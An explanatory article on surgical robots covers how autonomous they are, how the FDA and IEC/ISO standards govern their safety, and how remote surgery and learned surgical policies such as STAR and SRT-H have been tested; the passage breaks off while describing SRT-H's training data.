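# AI and robots in surgery: how they are tested, how regulators clear them, how patients fare and who is liable

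## What is a surgical robot, and how much does it decide for itself?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, guides or moves an instrument during an operation. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first robotic surgery, a neurosurgical biopsy, to 1985. Surgeons now use robots to remove gall bladders and prostates, replace knees and hips, and do smaller jobs such as hair transplants. The same review cites a US count in which the share of general surgery done with robots rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018.

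The term "surgical robot" covers machines that have little in common. Most reproduce every movement the surgeon makes, but a few do the cutting themselves, following a plan the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon watches. How engineers test a robot and who is liable for an injury depend a good deal on which kind it is.

### Who moves the tool

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is a telemanipulator, which means its instruments reproduce the movements a surgeon makes at a console. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the United States, describes the usual parts of such a system in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. The surgeon sits at the console and looks at a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient. A cart beside the operating table carries three or four jointed arms that hold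 the camera and the instruments.

The computer between hand and instrument still helps the surgeon. In ordinary keyhole surgery the instrument pivots at the incision, so its tip moves the opposite way from the hand, and the surgeon must constantly allow for this. The robot's software corrects for it automatically, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, explains. It can also shrink a large hand movement to a small one at the tip and filter out tremor, two functions that the FDA listed in a 2015 discussion paper on the FDAnews site. The newest da Vinci adds force feedback, which lets the surgeon feel resistance at the instrument, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that it received European clearance in September 2026. None of these features starts a movement, and the instruments stop when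 the surgeon's hands stop.

In many robotic knee replacements, the surgeon holds the saw directly. In Stryker's Mako, a familiar example, the saw is mounted on a robotic arm that moves freely as the surgeon pushes it, then resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. Engineers call such a boundary a virtual fixture. Think Surgical's TMINI, a handheld device, uses a plan made from a CT scan and shifts its motorized tool to compensate when the surgeon's hand drifts off the plan.

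Plan-executing robots make the cut themselves. Think Surgical's TSolution One mills bone to receive a hip or knee implant. Software prepares a plan for the patient's anatomy, the surgeon reviews it, and the robot cuts while the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor. Procept's AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon uses ultrasound and a camera in the urinary tract to map the tissue to be removed, and the jet follows the map. Such robots have been around since robotic surgery began in the United States. In 1993, when surgeons were trying out Robodoc, the forerunner of TSolution One, FDA engineer Theodore Stevens said that, like any computer, it "only does what you tell it to do".

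### Registration and feedback

A plan-executing robot, unlike a telemanipulator, needs spatial registration, which matches the scan used for the plan to the patient on the operating table, who may be lying at a slightly different angle. In a typical bone operation, the surgeon touches a series of points on the exposed bone with a tracked probe, and software pairs them with the same points on the scan. Because bone is rigid, a rotation *R* and a shift *t* are enough to map a point *p* on the scan to its position *Rp + t* in the operating room. No measurement is exact, so the software picks the *R* and *t* that minimize the sum of the squared mismatches between the paired points.

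Feedback control then keeps the tool on its path. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's position, a controller compares it with the planned position, and the motors correct the difference, typically a thousand times a second or more. This corrects for gravity and the resistance of the bone, but not for a bad registration, because the controller measures errors against the registered plan. If the registration is off by three millimeters, the cut will be too, even if the robot follows the plan exactly. Soft tissue is harder to register because it bends when an instrument touches it, and no single rotation and shift can describe the result. This is one reason automatic cutting was first used on bone. With a telemanipulator, the surgeon continuously matches the plan to the patient by eye and corrects a drifting instrument without thinking about it.

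### The levels of autonomy

Self-driving cars have long had a standard scale of automation. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed one for medical robots in *Medical robotics*, from level 0 to level 5. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) refined the definitions for surgery and graded the robots on the US market. They reserved level 0 for operations without a robot, so the robots themselves are graded from level 1 to level 5.

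| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | FDA-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Supports, steadies or restricts the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement directly and continuously | 42, da Vinci among them |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for a specific task | Supplies the details and selects the action | 4: AquaBeam, TMINI, Senhance, CorPath GRX |
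| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient and executes the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan, then approves it | 3: TSolution One, Mona Lisa 2.0, ARTAS iX |
| 4. High-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, executes it and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan and supervises | None |
| 5. Full autonomy | Plans and completes the whole procedure without prior approval | May intervene, but need not | None |

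The 2017 proposal describes the surgeon's control as continuous at level 1 and discrete at level 2. In its level 2 example, the surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors. At level 3, planning moves from the surgeon to the robot. AquaBeam and TSolution One both cut without a hand on the tool, but Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 2 and TSolution One at level 3. By their definitions, a level 2 robot cannot generate a plan and depends on the surgeon for that information, whereas TSolution One comes with software that designs the procedure. A level 4 robot would settle on one plan for the surgeon to approve or reject. It would also have to be able to finish the operation if nobody stepped in, although it could hand control back when its uncertainty grew too large.

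The other two machines at level 3 do narrower work. Biobot's Mona Lisa 2.0 proposes a set of prostate biopsies, which the doctor can change, and then positions the needle guide. Venus Concept's ARTAS iX tracks hair follicles on the scalp and harvests them one at a time, adjusting when the patient moves.

Lee and colleagues based these grades on public FDA records of decisions from January 2015 to December 2023, although the agency cleared its first surgical robot, a camera-positioning arm called AESOP, in 1993. After removing duplicates, they screened 37,981 records from three FDA databases, read 6,445 documents in full and traced 1,620 of them to 49 different robots. They counted only machines with a powered, computer-controlled part that handles an invasive instrument. This excluded navigation screens, as well as robots that deliver radiation, which need no incision. Of the 49 robots, 42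 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. Thirty-four were new since 2015, and the rest were older systems that had gained further clearances.

Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) had clinical test data in their submissions. All three level 3 robots had such data, as did three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1 did. Most robots reached the market because their makers showed that they were similar to a device already on sale, and that route often requires no trial in patients.

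The paper's results are weak evidence for the trend toward greater autonomy that it describes. Its table shows that all three level 3 robots were first cleared by 2015, and no others at that level followed in the next eight years. The growth is at level 2 and consists of three robots: Senhance and AquaBeam in 2017 and TMINI in 2023.

A single researcher screened the records behind these counts, working from public summaries and manufacturers' websites. Each robot's grade is based on its most autonomous function. CorPath GRX, which steers wires and catheters through blood vessels, is at level 2 because it has a set of automated movements, though the doctor drives it with a joystick. Grading robots by what they do for most of an operation would put even fewer above level 1.

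Alexander (2025), in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, reported that the FDA had cleared two more systems, Hugo and Versius Plus, both telemanipulators. By December 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

### How much of this is AI

"Physical AI" means software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them through a machine, here a surgical robot. The phrase comes mainly from companies that sell the technology. According to Fierce Network's *Here's why physical AI is a big deal*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, popularized it in a January 2025 keynote. The glossary pages *What Is Physical AI?* from Nvidia and *What is physical AI?* from IBM contrast it with AI that stays inside a computer and produces text or images. Surgeons have begun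 to use the phrase too, and the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Surgical AI* (2026) program had a slot on the computing "behind Physical AI".

*Bridging the Gap Between Digital Intelligence and Clinical Action*, a white paper by the robot-arm maker Kinova on the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology, usefully distinguishes a standard robot, which follows a fixed path, from one that recalculates its path within milliseconds when the patient moves or the tissue deforms. Kinova has a commercial interest in the subject, and the paper describes what such a robot should do more than what any product has done.

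Few machines on sale pass that test. Lee and colleagues found only two robots whose makers had declared machine learning to the FDA, Asensus Surgical's Senhance and Brainlab's Cirq. The learned software helped with registration, moved the camera and took measurements on the screen, but it did not cut. Three other robots (ARTAS iX, Smith and Nephew's CORI and Eigen's Artemis) were advertised as using machine learning, but their FDA summaries did not mention it. Lee and colleagues did not try to find out why. The ARTAS iX hair robot, which tracks its target and adjusts, probably comes closest to what Kinova describes.

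So a robot can have a good deal of autonomy with little or no AI. TSolution One has level 3 autonomy, and neither its FDA summary nor its marketing mentions machine learning. Cirq is at level 1, although its manufacturer has declared that it uses machine learning. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call the autonomy of bone-milling robots "programmed rather than learned", which is about right. Progress has been faster in laboratories, where a robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue. The 2026 review by Yang and colleagues concludes that AI in surgical robots still serves mainly as an aid to clinicians and has not fundamentally changed clinical practice.

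### Why the grades are in dispute

Some of the disagreement over levels is about where to start counting, not about what da Vinci does. The 2017 proposal put telemanipulators at level 0, because they simply produce the motion the surgeon wants, and started level 1 with virtual fixtures. Lee and colleagues put both at level 1.

The FDA's general description of surgical robots does not fit machines that mill bone. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical device", and it says on its web page about these machines that such a device is "not actually a robot", because it can do nothing to a patient unless a person is directly controlling it. There is some logic to this, since the international standard for robotics vocabulary requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy". The description fits da Vinci. The FDA also applied it to Senhance, which Lee and colleagues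 put at level 2, partly for its automatic camera. When a machine mills a thighbone, however, the surgeon supervises the cut rather than directly controlling it. The FDA's own product category for such machines, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, describes the execution of surgical movements "under user supervision".

Lee and colleagues put that same milling at level 3, while Gumbs and colleagues, in a perspective article from August 2026, put it at level 4. The three assessments differ because each focuses on a different part of the operation. Software drafts a plan, the surgeon revises and approves it, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches and can stop it. The FDA's wording is based on the human remaining in charge throughout. Gumbs and colleagues focus on the cutting, and stress that the machine does it rather than the surgeon's hand. Lee and colleagues set the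 level by who drafts and chooses the plan, and here the surgeon still chooses. The power to stop the robot has very little effect on the level on their scale, since a surgeon may supervise at any level and intervene even at level 5. On the scale that Gumbs and colleagues use, that power separates the lower levels from level 5, where no human is in the loop.

Level 3 is the better supported of the two numbers. Gumbs and colleagues describe levels 2 to 4 only as increasing degrees of autonomous action under supervision, which gives no reason to choose 4 over 2. In the 2017 proposal, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions, like a trainee under a senior surgeon, whereas a bone mill makes none once the plan is fixed. TSolution One could arguably be graded even lower than 3. Lee and colleagues' definition of level 3 includes constant monitoring that updates the plan during surgery, and the features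 they list for TSolution One include no such updating. Without it, the system is a planning program attached to a machine that makes preprogrammed cuts, which looks rather like level 2.

Gumbs and colleagues make a stronger case for their broader point, that medicine accepted autonomous machines years ago without calling them autonomous. Their examples include lasers that reshape the cornea and robots that aim radiation at brain tumors. They also describe a pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name". Lee and colleagues' count excludes most of these devices because they don't meet its definition of a surgical robot.

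The FDA's terminology is changing too. In slides for a military health symposium, the FDA listed surgical robots with "autonomous assistance features" among its examples of autonomous devices. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the agency's draft guidance of September 2026 excludes autonomous robots but covers systems under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". That wording could include a bone-milling robot. In December the agency held a two-day workshop called *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*.

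A robot's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. ARTAS iX, a hair-transplant robot, is at level 3, and its mistakes damage hair follicles and some skin. Da Vinci is at level 1, but surgeons use it close to large blood vessels, and it will reproduce their wrong movements. Autonomy does add a hazard of its own, and Yang and colleagues expected in 2017 that malfunctions would harm more patients as human oversight fell. But the severity of the harm depends on the organ and the procedure, which Lee and colleagues concede their levels do not capture. An August 2026 FDA discussion paper on devices that use generative AI also separates autonomy from harm. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the proposal has one axis for how independently the software acts and another for how much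 harm a wrong output could do. On a similar grid, ARTAS iX would rank high for independence and low for harm, and da Vinci the reverse.

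## How do engineers keep a surgical robot from causing harm?

Engineers who design surgical robots have to assume that some part will fail during an operation. They must identify the failures that could injure the patient, make them rare, and make sure the robot reacts safely when one happens anyway. A safe reaction is harder to define in surgery than in a factory, where a robot that stops moving is usually harmless.

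### From the surgeon's hand to the tissue

In a telemanipulator, sensors in the console's hand controls measure the surgeon's movement many times a second. A computer scales and filters this movement, then calculates how far each joint of the robot's arm must turn. Motors turn the joints, often by pulling thin cables that run down the instrument to its wrist and jaws. A camera sends video of the result back to the console.

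A faulty sensor in a hand control can signal a movement the surgeon never made. The computer can crash or send its commands late. If a position sensor in the arm gives a wrong reading, the controller corrects an error that does not exist and drives the instrument off course. A snapped cable can leave the jaws stuck open or shut. If the video fails, the surgeon cannot see instruments that are still inside the patient. Most of these failures have happened. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes reports to the FDA of uncontrolled movements, lost or blurred video, and broken pieces of instruments that fell into patients.

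Many instruments also cut and seal tissue with high-frequency current. If the insulation tears, the current can jump to tissue the surgeon did not mean to touch. Even intact insulation lets a little current through, because two conductors with an insulator between them act as a capacitor. The surgical robot standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), describes this stray current as "unavoidable", so designers have to keep it small and give it a harmless path.

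A motor strong enough to hold an arm steady can also tear tissue, and without force feedback the surgeon has to judge by eye how hard the arm is pulling. The arms can hit each other, the patient or the staff. The FDA's 2015 discussion paper, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, therefore lists procedures for avoiding collisions and recovering from them. Robots that carry out a preset plan add the risk of a bad registration, in which the plan is misaligned with the patient's anatomy.

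### One hazard, step by step

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out a process but no requirements for how strong or accurate a robot must be. The manufacturer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose the hazard is an instrument that moves without a command. The manufacturer first defines what the robot is for and who will use it, because a stray movement is more dangerous beside the aorta than in a hair transplant. It then traces how the movement could lead to harm. For example, a position sensor fails, the controller drives the arm the wrong way while the tip is next to a large vein, and the vein tears.

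The manufacturer then estimates the risk, which combines severity and probability. The severity is high, since the patient could bleed to death. The probability is the chance that the instrument moves by itself multiplied by the chance that the movement injures someone. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the sensor failed in one operation in 100,000, and one such failure in 20 tore a vessel, the injury would occur once in two million operations. The manufacturer compares the result with the limit it set earlier.

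If the risk is too high, the standard lists ways to reduce it in order of preference. A safer design comes first, such as a motor too weak to make a violent movement. Protective devices come next, such as a second sensor that stops the arm when its reading disagrees with the first sensor's. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people remembering them. If the second sensor caught 99 failures in 100, the injury would occur once in 200 million operations. The injury would be more frequent if both sensors shared a power supply and could fail together.

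Some risk always remains. The instrument may travel a few millimeters before it stops, and the stop may create a new hazard that the manufacturer has to assess. After the robot goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep checking its risk estimates against what happens in hospitals.

Such estimates can be quite subjective. In *Safety Issues in the Development of an Innovative Medical Parallel Robot* (2023), Pisla, Crisan and colleagues applied ISO 14971 to an experimental robot that operates through a single incision. Ten people with medical or engineering backgrounds scored the severity and probability of 12 hazards, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores for the probability of a power failure ranged from 35 to 65.

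The team then added the two scores. A catastrophic but very unlikely hazard (100 for severity, 5 for probability) therefore gets 105 and counts as medium risk, while a moderate hazard with an even chance of happening (50 for each) gets 100 and, oddly, counts as low. Multiplying the scores would reverse the order, giving 500 and 2,500. Giving severity extra weight is defensible, but which hazards engineers work on first depends on whether they add or multiply.

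### Broken parts and unsafe commands

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part or function could fail, then the causes, the effects on the patient and the remedy. Pisla and colleagues used it on the same robot. One failure they listed was an arm reaching the end of its travel, and the remedy was a proximity sensor at each end of the track. For other failures, they added redundant sensors, a second communication protocol and an external power supply.

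The method is less good at finding dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as the highest-scoring hazard in Pisla and colleagues' risk assessment. The robot tilts its camera by tilting a platform that also carries the two instruments, which shifts the points where the instruments pass through the body wall and stretches the tissue. The team pulled on seven samples of pork rib muscle until they tore, and the weakest gave way at about 37 newtons. In their simulation, tilting the camera fully stretched the tissue by 10 mm, which took about 25 newtons in the weakest sample. The team considered this acceptable, but it is about two-thirds of the force that tore the sample, and living tissue can be damaged well before it tears.

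System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, from the surgeon down to the motors. For each command they ask four things:

- Is it dangerous if the command does not come?
- Is it dangerous if it does come?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
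- Could it end too soon or last too long?

The command to open the jaws is safe after the surgeon has sealed the vessel but dangerous before. Analysts then look for what could cause the jaws to open while the vessel is unsealed, such as a failed part or a delayed image that still shows the seal intact after it has slipped.

Alemzadeh, Leveson and colleagues describe a case from the FDA reports that shows what a failure mode table can leave out. During a chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot went into an error state from which it could not recover. The staff had too little training to deal with this. The surgeon apparently decided to work the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robot. The operation ran very long, the gas that held the operating space open escaped, and the patient was injured. A failure mode table would list the component failure with "robot stops"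 as its effect, but most of what went wrong happened after the robot stopped.

System-theoretic analysis produces no probabilities, so a manufacturer cannot use it to show that a risk is below its limit. The results also depend on how well the analysts know the operating room. ISO 14971 does not require either method, and a manufacturer can use both.

### What the software and robot standards require

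IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, sets out three safety classes in its 2006 edition, as amended in 2015. Software is in class A if its failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B if the possible injury is not serious, and class C if someone could die or be seriously hurt. Software that moves a surgical instrument will normally be in class C. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, because engineers can measure how often a bearing wears out but not how often an undiscovered bug will cause a failure.

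For class C software, the manufacturer must write down what the software has to do, design it down to the individual unit, and test the units separately and together. The manufacturer must also link every safety function to the hazard it controls and to the test that checks it. Code bought from other companies needs its own assessment, and every later change goes through the same controls. These steps make careless programming less likely, but they cannot make up for a bad requirement, such as a force limit set too high. They also suit a learned policy poorly, because nobody writes that kind of program line by line.

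The standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, builds on the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires a device to stay safe when any single fault occurs. The robot standard also requires the risk to stay acceptable if the surgeon loses some of the information needed to operate, such as the picture, or if control of the instrument's motion gets worse. It covers bone mills as well as keyhole robots, and it extends to other powered equipment in use at the same time.

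Both requirements refer to "unacceptable" risk, judged against the limit the manufacturer set under ISO 14971, and neither specifies a number of milliseconds or newtons. If a robot meets the standard, its remaining risks are presumed acceptable unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. The IEC amended the text in 2023, after changes to the general standard. A draft revision, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), keeps the same basic scope and explicitly excludes radiotherapy machines.

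### The usual safeguards

Designers often fit two position sensors to a joint, one on the motor and one on the joint itself. If the cable connecting the motor to the joint snaps, the motor turns but the joint does not, and the mismatch between the readings reveals the fault. Two readings alone cannot show which sensor is wrong, so the robot usually stops when they disagree. A third sensor allows a majority vote but adds wiring to an arm that has to stay slim.

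A watchdog timer guards against a frozen computer. It is a separate circuit that counts down, and the control program has to reset it every few milliseconds. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit cuts power to the motors. The brakes, which need electricity to stay open, then clamp the joints. The watchdog cannot detect a program that runs on time but calculates the wrong answer, so designers also limit what the motors may do.

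Engineers can limit a surgical robot's force by capping the current to its motors. The cap is imprecise because cable friction and the leverage of a long instrument make the force at the tip differ from the force at the motor. A cap low enough to protect a thin vein may also prevent the robot from pushing a needle through tough tissue.

Limiting an instrument's speed reduces how far it travels after a fault. An instrument moving at speed *v* travels *vt* during the time *t* the system takes to detect the fault, then *v*²/2*a* while it brakes at deceleration *a*. At 50 mm/s, with 10 ms for detection and braking at 1,000 mm/s², it travels 0.5 mm plus 1.25 mm, or 1.75 mm in all. At 25 mm/s, the total is under 0.6 mm. Halving the speed cuts the distance by about two-thirds in this example because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

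### When stopping is dangerous

All these safeguards end by stopping the robot, which can itself hurt the patient. Suppose the robot's jaws are holding a bleeding artery shut. If the stop cuts all power and the jaws go slack, the artery bleeds. If the jaws lock instead, the artery stays closed, but the staff may not be able to free the instrument when they need to reach the wound. Holding still is also risky when the tissue is moving, for example when a needle is halfway through the wall of a beating heart.

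The designer therefore has to decide separately what happens to the arm, the grip and the electric current. In the artery example, the sensible choice is to hold the arm still, keep the jaws closed and switch off the current. Bedside staff also need a way to open the jaws by hand. The IEC standard distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop, which halts movement but keeps the system able to resume. A person or the software can trigger a protective stop, and the designer can make it also cut off the instrument's energy.

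When a safety check stops the robot, it matters a great deal whether the robot can resume. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 536 reports of system errors, which the robot's safety checks raise when they detect a fault. In 330 of them, the surgical team finished the operation without the robot. Hospitals and manufacturers are probably more likely to report a stop that ruined an operation than one that delayed it by two minutes, so the true share is likely lower. Still, a sensor that raises false alarms is also a hazard, so more sensitive checks do not always make the patient safer.

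Stopping partway is less dangerous for a robot that mills bone, because bone does not bleed like an artery when the cutter lifts away. The surgeon can usually restart the robot or finish with hand tools, provided that the leg has not moved and spoiled the registration. Robots that choose their own movements will be harder to make safe. In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) write that from level 3 upward on their autonomy scale, the system has to recognize an unexpected event itself and then either deal with it or ask the surgeon to take over, so its reaction time affects safety.

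### How latency turns into distance

Latency is the delay between a command and the surgeon seeing its effect. With a latency of 200 ms, a tool tip moving at 50 mm/s travels 50 × 0.2 = 10 mm before the surgeon sees that movement. If the surgeon stops when the picture shows the tip at the edge of an artery, the tip is already 10 mm past that point, not counting the distance it travels during the surgeon's reaction time. Slowing the tool to 5 mm/s reduces the 10 mm to 1 mm, but the operation takes longer.

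With the console in the same room, the delay is small enough for surgeons to ignore, but it grows with distance. Light in glass fiber covers about 200,000 km a second, so every 100 km adds a millisecond to the round trip, and switching equipment adds more. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, measured an average delay of 47.5 ms between Beijing and Urumqi, which are 2,800 km apart. Light alone would take at least 28 ms to make that round trip.

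The longest-distance remote operation reported is a heart operation in May 2026. According to *From the operating room to the cloud* (Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti, 2026), a surgeon in Guyana operated on a patient in India, nearly 20,000 km away, with a delay of 290 to 300 ms. The shortest route between the two cities is about 14,000 km, so the larger figure may be the length of the cable route. Better equipment could not reduce the delay over 20,000 km of fiber to less than 200 ms.

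These figures cover only the network. The surgeon also has to wait for the camera picture to be compressed, decoded and displayed. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* cites a test on artificial tissue over 300 km in which commands took 18 ms to arrive and the video took 350 ms, longer than the network delay from Guyana to India. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports a much shorter delay, about 12 ms on the console's display, in five operations.

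| Connection | Reported delay | Tip travel at 50 mm/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, five operations | 12 ms | 0.6 mm | Brazilian case series |
| Beijing–Urumqi, 2,800 km | 47.5 ms (network) | 2.4 mm | Wang and colleagues |
| New York–Strasbourg, 2001, 6,200 km | 155 ms | 7.8 mm | Yadav and colleagues |
| Guyana–India, 2026 | 290–300 ms (network) | 14.5–15 mm | Yadav and colleagues |
| Artificial tissue, 300 km | 368 ms (commands plus video) | 18.4 mm | *A Review of Robotic Surgery* |

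Researchers have not settled how much delay is too much. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, cites experiments in which performance changed measurably at 70 to 100 ms and the robot became much harder to operate at 100 to 150 ms. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites simulator work in which remote surgery was feasible below 200 ms and surgeons failed to finish the task only beyond 800 ms. In the pig study itself, surgeons completed standard tasks with delays of 107 to 132 ms without a significant loss of performance.

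The limits differ partly because researchers measured different things. A surgeon can still finish a needle exercise at a delay that makes the work slower and less exact. With a short delay, the surgeon's hand still goes straight to the target, but with a longer one it overshoots, corrects, and then corrects again because the picture does not yet show the first correction.

Yadav and colleagues give somewhat inconsistent limits for delay. Their text allows up to 200 or 300 ms for direct control of instruments, but their checklist for hospitals sets a limit of about 150 ms. The delay in the operation from Guyana was nearly twice the checklist's limit. They report that the operation had no adverse events, but their source is a trade publication, and they advise caution about several record cases that rest on press reports or company announcements.

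### Remote surgery on trial

Surgeons have operated remotely since 2001, when a team in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. A Canadian service followed in 2003, and Yadav and colleagues cite 21 of its operations, performed across 400 km with no serious complications during surgery. The London Clinic (2026) announced the first remote robotic operation from the United Kingdom, on a patient in Gibraltar 2,400 km away. Remote surgery is therefore possible, but these cases have no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether it is as reliable as having the surgeon in the room.

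Wang and colleagues ran the first randomized trial comparing remote with local robotic surgery. It included 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals who needed either their prostate removed or a tumor cut out of a kidney. Each surgeon had done more than 500 robot-assisted operations. An operation counted as a success if it went as planned, with no obvious injury to a large vessel or neighboring organ, no switch to another method and no postponement because of a malfunction. A remote operation counted as a failure if a surgeon in the room took over.

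Nine of the 72 patients withdrew, and most of them chose a da Vinci operation instead. The researchers attributed the withdrawals to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and in remote surgery. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. After filling in the missing results statistically, the researchers estimated that remote surgery was 2 percentage points more likely to succeed than local surgery, with a 95% interval from 3 points worse to 15 points better. Remote surgery therefore met the standard they had set beforehand, which was to be less than 10 points worse.

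That margin is generous, and the trial was small. With no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which kind of operation they had done, although they used fixed criteria and kept video. At least one author is affiliated with the robot's manufacturer. The trial is good evidence that experienced surgeons can do these two operations over excellent dedicated lines, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters and provides little evidence about ordinary internet connections.

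The network caused almost no problems. The remote operations lost an average of 0 to 1.5 video frames each, depending on the route. The only failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the patient was under anesthesia. The only interruption in the Brazilian series also came from a cable in the operating room, which someone had unplugged. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the operation.

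### Lost connections and intruders

Wang and colleagues used dedicated lines with a backup, and put a second console beside the patient. Somebody also has to notice when the connection worsens. The standard tool is the "ping" command, which times a small message to the other end and back, but it was designed for network engineers. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* describes a delay monitor built for surgeons and nurses, which its developers tried in 15 remote adrenal operations. The review also argues for a warning when the delay increases.

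Engineers also have to plan for a lost connection. If commands stop arriving, the robot should hold its position instead of continuing its last movement. The surgeon's hands will have moved by the time the link returns, so the instrument would jump if the robot followed them immediately. The robot should therefore wait until the surgeon re-engages the controls.

An attacker who breaks into the line between the surgeon's console and the robot could send false commands, which is worse than cutting the connection. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, and authentication lets the robot reject commands that do not come from the right console. Numbering the commands lets the robot reject a genuine one that an attacker has recorded and sent again. These measures do not stop an attacker from flooding the line with traffic, so engineers defend against that as they would against any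 other lost connection.

The danger extends beyond remote surgery because many robots are connected to a hospital network. Staff seem poorly prepared. Yadav and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of the clinical respondents were familiar with the cybersecurity of surgical robots, and only about a quarter knew of their own organization's cybersecurity policy.

The final safeguard against both accidents and attacks is a surgeon at the bedside who can finish the operation. This is a problem for the main argument for remote surgery, that it can bring specialists to places that have none. If a hospital has no surgeon who can take over a prostate removal halfway through, it has no safe way to finish the operation if the connection fails, and a hospital that does have one has less need for a remote surgeon.

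## How is a robot that has learned to operate tested before it meets a patient?

A learned policy is a control program, trained on recorded examples or by trial and error, that turns camera images into robot movements. An engineer can read a bone mill's program and find the line that limits the depth of the cut, but a learned policy consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the robot will do when a clip slips. Testers therefore have to watch the robot operate. They usually start in simulation, then use artificial tissue (a "phantom"), organs removed from animals, and finally live animals. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, which covers 220 studies up to March 2026, found no report of a policy trained by trial and error operating autonomously on a person.

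### Sewing pig intestine

In 2016, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed soft tissue in a living animal, joining the cut ends of a pig's intestine that researchers held still outside the body. A person supervised each step, and 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment. In Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*, Blake Hannaford, a robotics researcher at the University of Washington, called the work a technical breakthrough. But he doubted that surgeons would use it much soon, since they often join bowel with staplers.

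The 2022 version of STAR worked through keyhole incisions, where the bowel moves with every breath. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software proposed two stitching plans and the operator picked one. After each stitch the robot imaged the bowel again, and if the tissue had moved more than 3 mm, it prompted the operator to start a new plan. A neural network tracked markers on the tissue to detect the pause between breaths, so that the robot could sew while the bowel was still. The stitching followed programmed geometry, so STAR is closer to a robot that executes a plan than to one that runs a learned policy.

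On phantoms, STAR placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt and spaced them more evenly than surgeons did. In four live pigs it placed only 66% of 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, although the team had added human checks, including approval before each firing of the needle. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the drop to swollen tissue, leaking gas, bending tools and differences in the animals' size, none of which were present in the phantom tests. The robot took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for a surgeon operating on a single comparison pig.

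A week later the researchers raised the pressure in the joined bowel until it leaked or reached 1.2 psi. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's four held to that limit, but the other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. These results give only weak support to Saeidi and colleagues' conclusion that the robot could match expert surgeons on leaks.

### How SRT-H learned to clip and cut

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a learned policy chose the robot's movements during part of a gallbladder removal. The system (short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) was developed mainly at Johns Hopkins and Stanford and ran on a research version of da Vinci. Before surgeons can remove a gallbladder, they have to close and cut two thin tubes, the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. SRT-H did this part of the operation. It grasped the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips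 on one tube, cut between them and then did the same to the other tube. The team divided the work into 17 steps: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants with no clinical role, trained by a surgical resident, moved the robot by hand from a console and recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours, on 34 pig gallbladders. To get so many demonstrations from so few organs, they repeated each step on the same tissue, using clips that did not lock and scissors that they did not fully close. The policy was trained on many movements but the anatomy of only 34 animals, and one assistant handled 31 of those.

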